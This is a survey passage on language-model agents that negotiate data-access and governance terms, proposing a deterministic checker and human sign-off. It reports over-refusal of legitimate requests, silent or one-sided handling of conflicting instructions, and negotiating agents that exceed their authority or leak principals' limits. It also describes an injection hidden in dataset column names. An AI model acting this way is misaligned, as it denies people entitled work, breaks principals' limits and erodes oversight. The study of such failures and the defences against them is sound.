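Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval*, used a small language model from Mistral to operate a data-space connector. Three providers' catalogues contained 30 datasets. Some were traps that offered the right data on terms the user couldn't meet, such as a price above the user's budget or a restriction to the German state of Lower Saxony. The model had to compare the terms with the user's location, budget, purpose and type of organisation. It then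 chose an offer and had the connector conclude the contract.

The system fulfilled the request, or correctly refused it, in 89% of 600 runs, and it never obtained data that the user wasn't entitled to. Most of its errors were refusals of legitimate requests. It succeeded in at least 96% of runs when the request used precise terms, but in only 72% when the wording was casual. Part of that gap arose because a script answered the model's follow-up questions in the test, sometimes with too little detail.

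In another 600 runs, Grunewald and colleagues varied only the user's location, and the user was ineligible in 330 of them. A verification agent, which ran on the same language model, wrongly approved 3 of the 330. The provider's connector checks signed credentials with ordinary code, and it blocked all 330, so no data moved. They plan to add a deterministic policy engine to prevent wrong approvals by the agent.

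### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

A model that receives two contradictory rules should report the problem before acting. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this in writing tasks, such as an email that must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 and 2025.

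When asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 achieved an F1 score of 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 87.3%. F1 penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. When the models had to carry out an instruction with one or two conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the conflict in 45% of cases, while GPT-4o completed the task without comment in 97.5%.

Models also tended to follow whichever requirement came last, which works like an unintended precedence rule. If the hospital's retention limit and the university's minimum were in the same prompt, their order could determine which one the agent followed.

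GPT-4o asked for clarification in 1% of cases, and in 96% when its prompt told it to look for conflicts. With that prompt, it also asked for clarification on about 40% of the instructions that contained no conflict.

A newer test found a similar gap. In November, *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal rank, such as representing both the buyer and the seller. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of cases when asked directly, but stated it in only 22% while working on a task.

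In 45% of their answers, the models followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of these leaned towards one side. With the buyer and seller, 62% of the apparent compromises favoured the buyer. If the hospital and the university asked a model to mediate, it might likewise present a one-sided proposal as a middle course. (Another language model rated the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.)

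Neither test includes the strongest current models, which may disclose conflicts more often. Until someone tests those models, it is safer to ask a model about conflicts in a separate step, before it starts the task. If both rules already exist as code, a logic solver is better because it doesn't depend on the wording of the question.

### Deals that break the principal's instructions

A human agent who negotiates for someone else, called the principal, has legal duties towards that person. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) draws on an authoritative summary of US agency law to turn five of these duties into automatic checks. The main score depends on three of the duties: the agent must not accept terms worse than the principal's limit, must not exceed its authority, and must keep the principal's secrets.

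In Liu's benchmark, agents negotiate for a simulated principal over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each agent has two thresholds. It may accept an offer above the upper threshold without asking the principal, must ask before accepting an offer between the two, and must never accept an offer below the lower threshold.

Of the 13,755 agreements that 17 open-weight models reached, 48% broke at least one of the three duties. For the most faithful model, a version of Gemma 4, the figure was 18%. The models got the right outcome, whether a deal or a correct refusal, without a breach in 6% to 75% of scenarios. A simple program with fixed rules did so in 92%, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built.

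The most common breach was revealing the principal's limit. In one case, an internet provider had offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent asked for $165 but said she would file a complaint if she got less than $145. The provider then settled for $145. Liu programmed the other side to exploit such disclosures, which real opponents often fail to do.

In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit during the talks. After the change, 13% of the agreements met only the old limit. An agent can therefore negotiate on outdated instructions, much as a program can act on an approval that is no longer valid.

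Liu also gave one model, Qwen3.5 9B, a guard in ordinary code that checked each binding step. The guard removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. It did not protect secrets, because it didn't read the messages, and the overall success rate did not rise significantly. The benchmark does not cover the strongest commercial models.

None of these experiments had agents negotiate governance rules:

| Study | What the agents or models dealt with |
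|---|---|
| Albayaydh and Zhao | Shares of goods, auction bids and the division of jobs |
| Lorenzoni and colleagues | Offers that scripts generated |
| Grunewald and colleagues | Posted terms of use, which agents could only accept or refuse |
| He and colleagues, *ConInstruct* | Contradictory writing instructions |
| Lee and colleagues, *Silent Arbitration* | Contradictory roles |
| Liu | Prices, refunds and similar claims |

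The data-space experiment comes closest because its terms are real access rules, but the agents could not change them. A retention period is a number, so models may bargain over it much as they do over a price. It is harder to guess how they would trade a reporting duty against a restriction on use.

### Should agents write the terms that bind them?

Lee and Lee would let agents draft terms but not publish them. They hold that an agent should be subject to a data space's policies but never their author, meaning the party whose act makes a policy binding. An agent has no legal personality, so only the organisation that signed the contract can be held to it.

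In Lee and Lee's design, publication requires an approval that no agent can obtain on its own. But an agent can write a harmful draft that a person then approves. An attacker could cause this by hiding an instruction in a dataset's column names, which the drafting agent reads. The design can only make this harder, for example by sending risky changes to two reviewers.

Lee and Lee tried 90 single changes to a sample agreement, and 75 of them altered what it allowed or weakened a duty. Of these 75 changes, 69 changed the text of the policy. Their criteria for risky changes, read literally, missed 33 of the 69, including many that narrowed a ban. A broader reading caught all 69 but also flagged 15 changes that had no effect. They did not test whether reviewers would reject the flagged changes. They estimate that a central team would need one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating organisations.

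The case for letting agents agree terms starts from the cost of negotiating without them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that automation can extend bargaining to suppliers that a firm could never afford to negotiate with individually. It also warns that an agent's systematic errors would affect all those contracts. Grunewald and colleagues add that, without such agents, developers have to program each negotiation around the provider's particular policy.

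Bandara and colleagues go further by having the model itself interpret the rules. These come in four layers, from rules for the whole organisation down to rules for the current situation, and the model then proceeds, changes its plan or asks a person. They compare this to good employees, who follow rules they have internalised more reliably than rules enforced through surveillance. But they concede that a model rereads the rules each time instead of internalising them, may judge the same case differently, and is open to manipulation. These concessions seriously weaken the comparison, especially for decisions that commit an organisation.

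The two positions are compatible if the agent only chooses within a range that a person has approved, because that person still sets the limits. Lee and Lee's proof that agents cannot give themselves new rights assumes that every agreement matches the provider's stored policy. To keep that protection, the hospital would have to store the range as its policy, and software would have to check that the agreed period is within it.

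### Propose, check and sign

In the resulting division of labour, the model proposes terms, a deterministic checker compares them with the principal's limits, and a person signs when the agent lacks the authority to do so. No study has yet tested all three together on governance rules.

Suppose the hospital offers only de-identified data. Its agent may agree to storage for up to 18 months. The privacy officer must sign any agreement for longer than that, and nobody in the negotiation may agree to more than 24 months.

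| Terms the model proposes | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| 16 months | Passes them on for automatic signature |
| 22 months | Holds them for the privacy officer |
| 30 months | Rejects them and tells the model to try again |
| 16 months, with a note that the university may share the data with a contractor | Rejects them, because the note adds a term that the checker cannot evaluate |

A negotiation would then go through four steps:

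1. The model reads the university's message and enters its proposed terms in a form with fixed fields.
2. The checker compares every field with the current limits. If the model wants to accept an offer, the checker looks up the terms of that offer, because the word "accept" contains none.
3. If the terms need approval, the officer sees exactly what the hospital would be agreeing to. Her approval should have the properties that Lee and Lee require for publishing a policy: it works once, expires soon and covers only the exact text she saw.
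4. A separate program confirms that the limits haven't changed, then signs and sends the agreement.

The model never holds the signing key. This matters because a human agent can sometimes bind a principal without permission if the other side had good reason to believe the agent was authorised. To prevent a dispute over authority, the hospital and the university can agree beforehand that only signed terms are binding and that the agents' messages add nothing to them.

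### What the checker can guarantee

Let *M* be the set of terms that the hospital allows, with the officer's signature where necessary. For every signed agreement *t*, the checker guarantees that

*t* ∈ *M*.

This guarantee holds no matter how badly the model reasons or what an attacker has planted in its messages. It requires that every binding message pass through the checker, that the limits be correct and current, and that both parties understand the fields in the same way. The verification layer that Albayaydh and Zhao tested does not provide this guarantee, because it enforces the rules of the exchange but has no information about either principal's limits.

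If the hospital prefers everything in *M* to having no deal, the checker also ensures individual rationality for the hospital. It does not ensure efficiency or a good bargain. In the earlier bargaining example, the hospital valued 12 months at 0.6, 24 months at 0.4 and no deal at 0.3. A model that always gave in and proposed 24 months would stay within the limits but lose the hospital two thirds of its possible gain. The officer might notice this after several requests. But if the agent always conceded the full 18 months it may grant by itself, she would not see those deals. Someone should therefore review the average outcome as well as individual contracts.

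Checking each agreement separately also misses their combined effect, as when ten individually harmless data releases together identify patients. Keeping a running total of what each partner has received helps only if someone has worked out which combinations are dangerous.

Secrets need separate protection. The hospital could restrict the agents to exchanging completed forms, with no free text. It could also keep the limits out of the model's prompt, since a model cannot reveal a number it was never given. Capping the number of attempts would help keep rejections from giving the limits away. Training a model to refuse improper questions isn't enough. In one of Lee and Lee's experiments, 27 of the 52 answers that leaked a protected value were refusals that quoted it.

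The checker also cannot verify that a statement is true, so a claim of ethics approval still needs a signed credential. It cannot determine what a rule means either, so someone with the authority to decide must settle whether "de-identified" data may include doctors' notes and how the clause on sharing only what is necessary applies.
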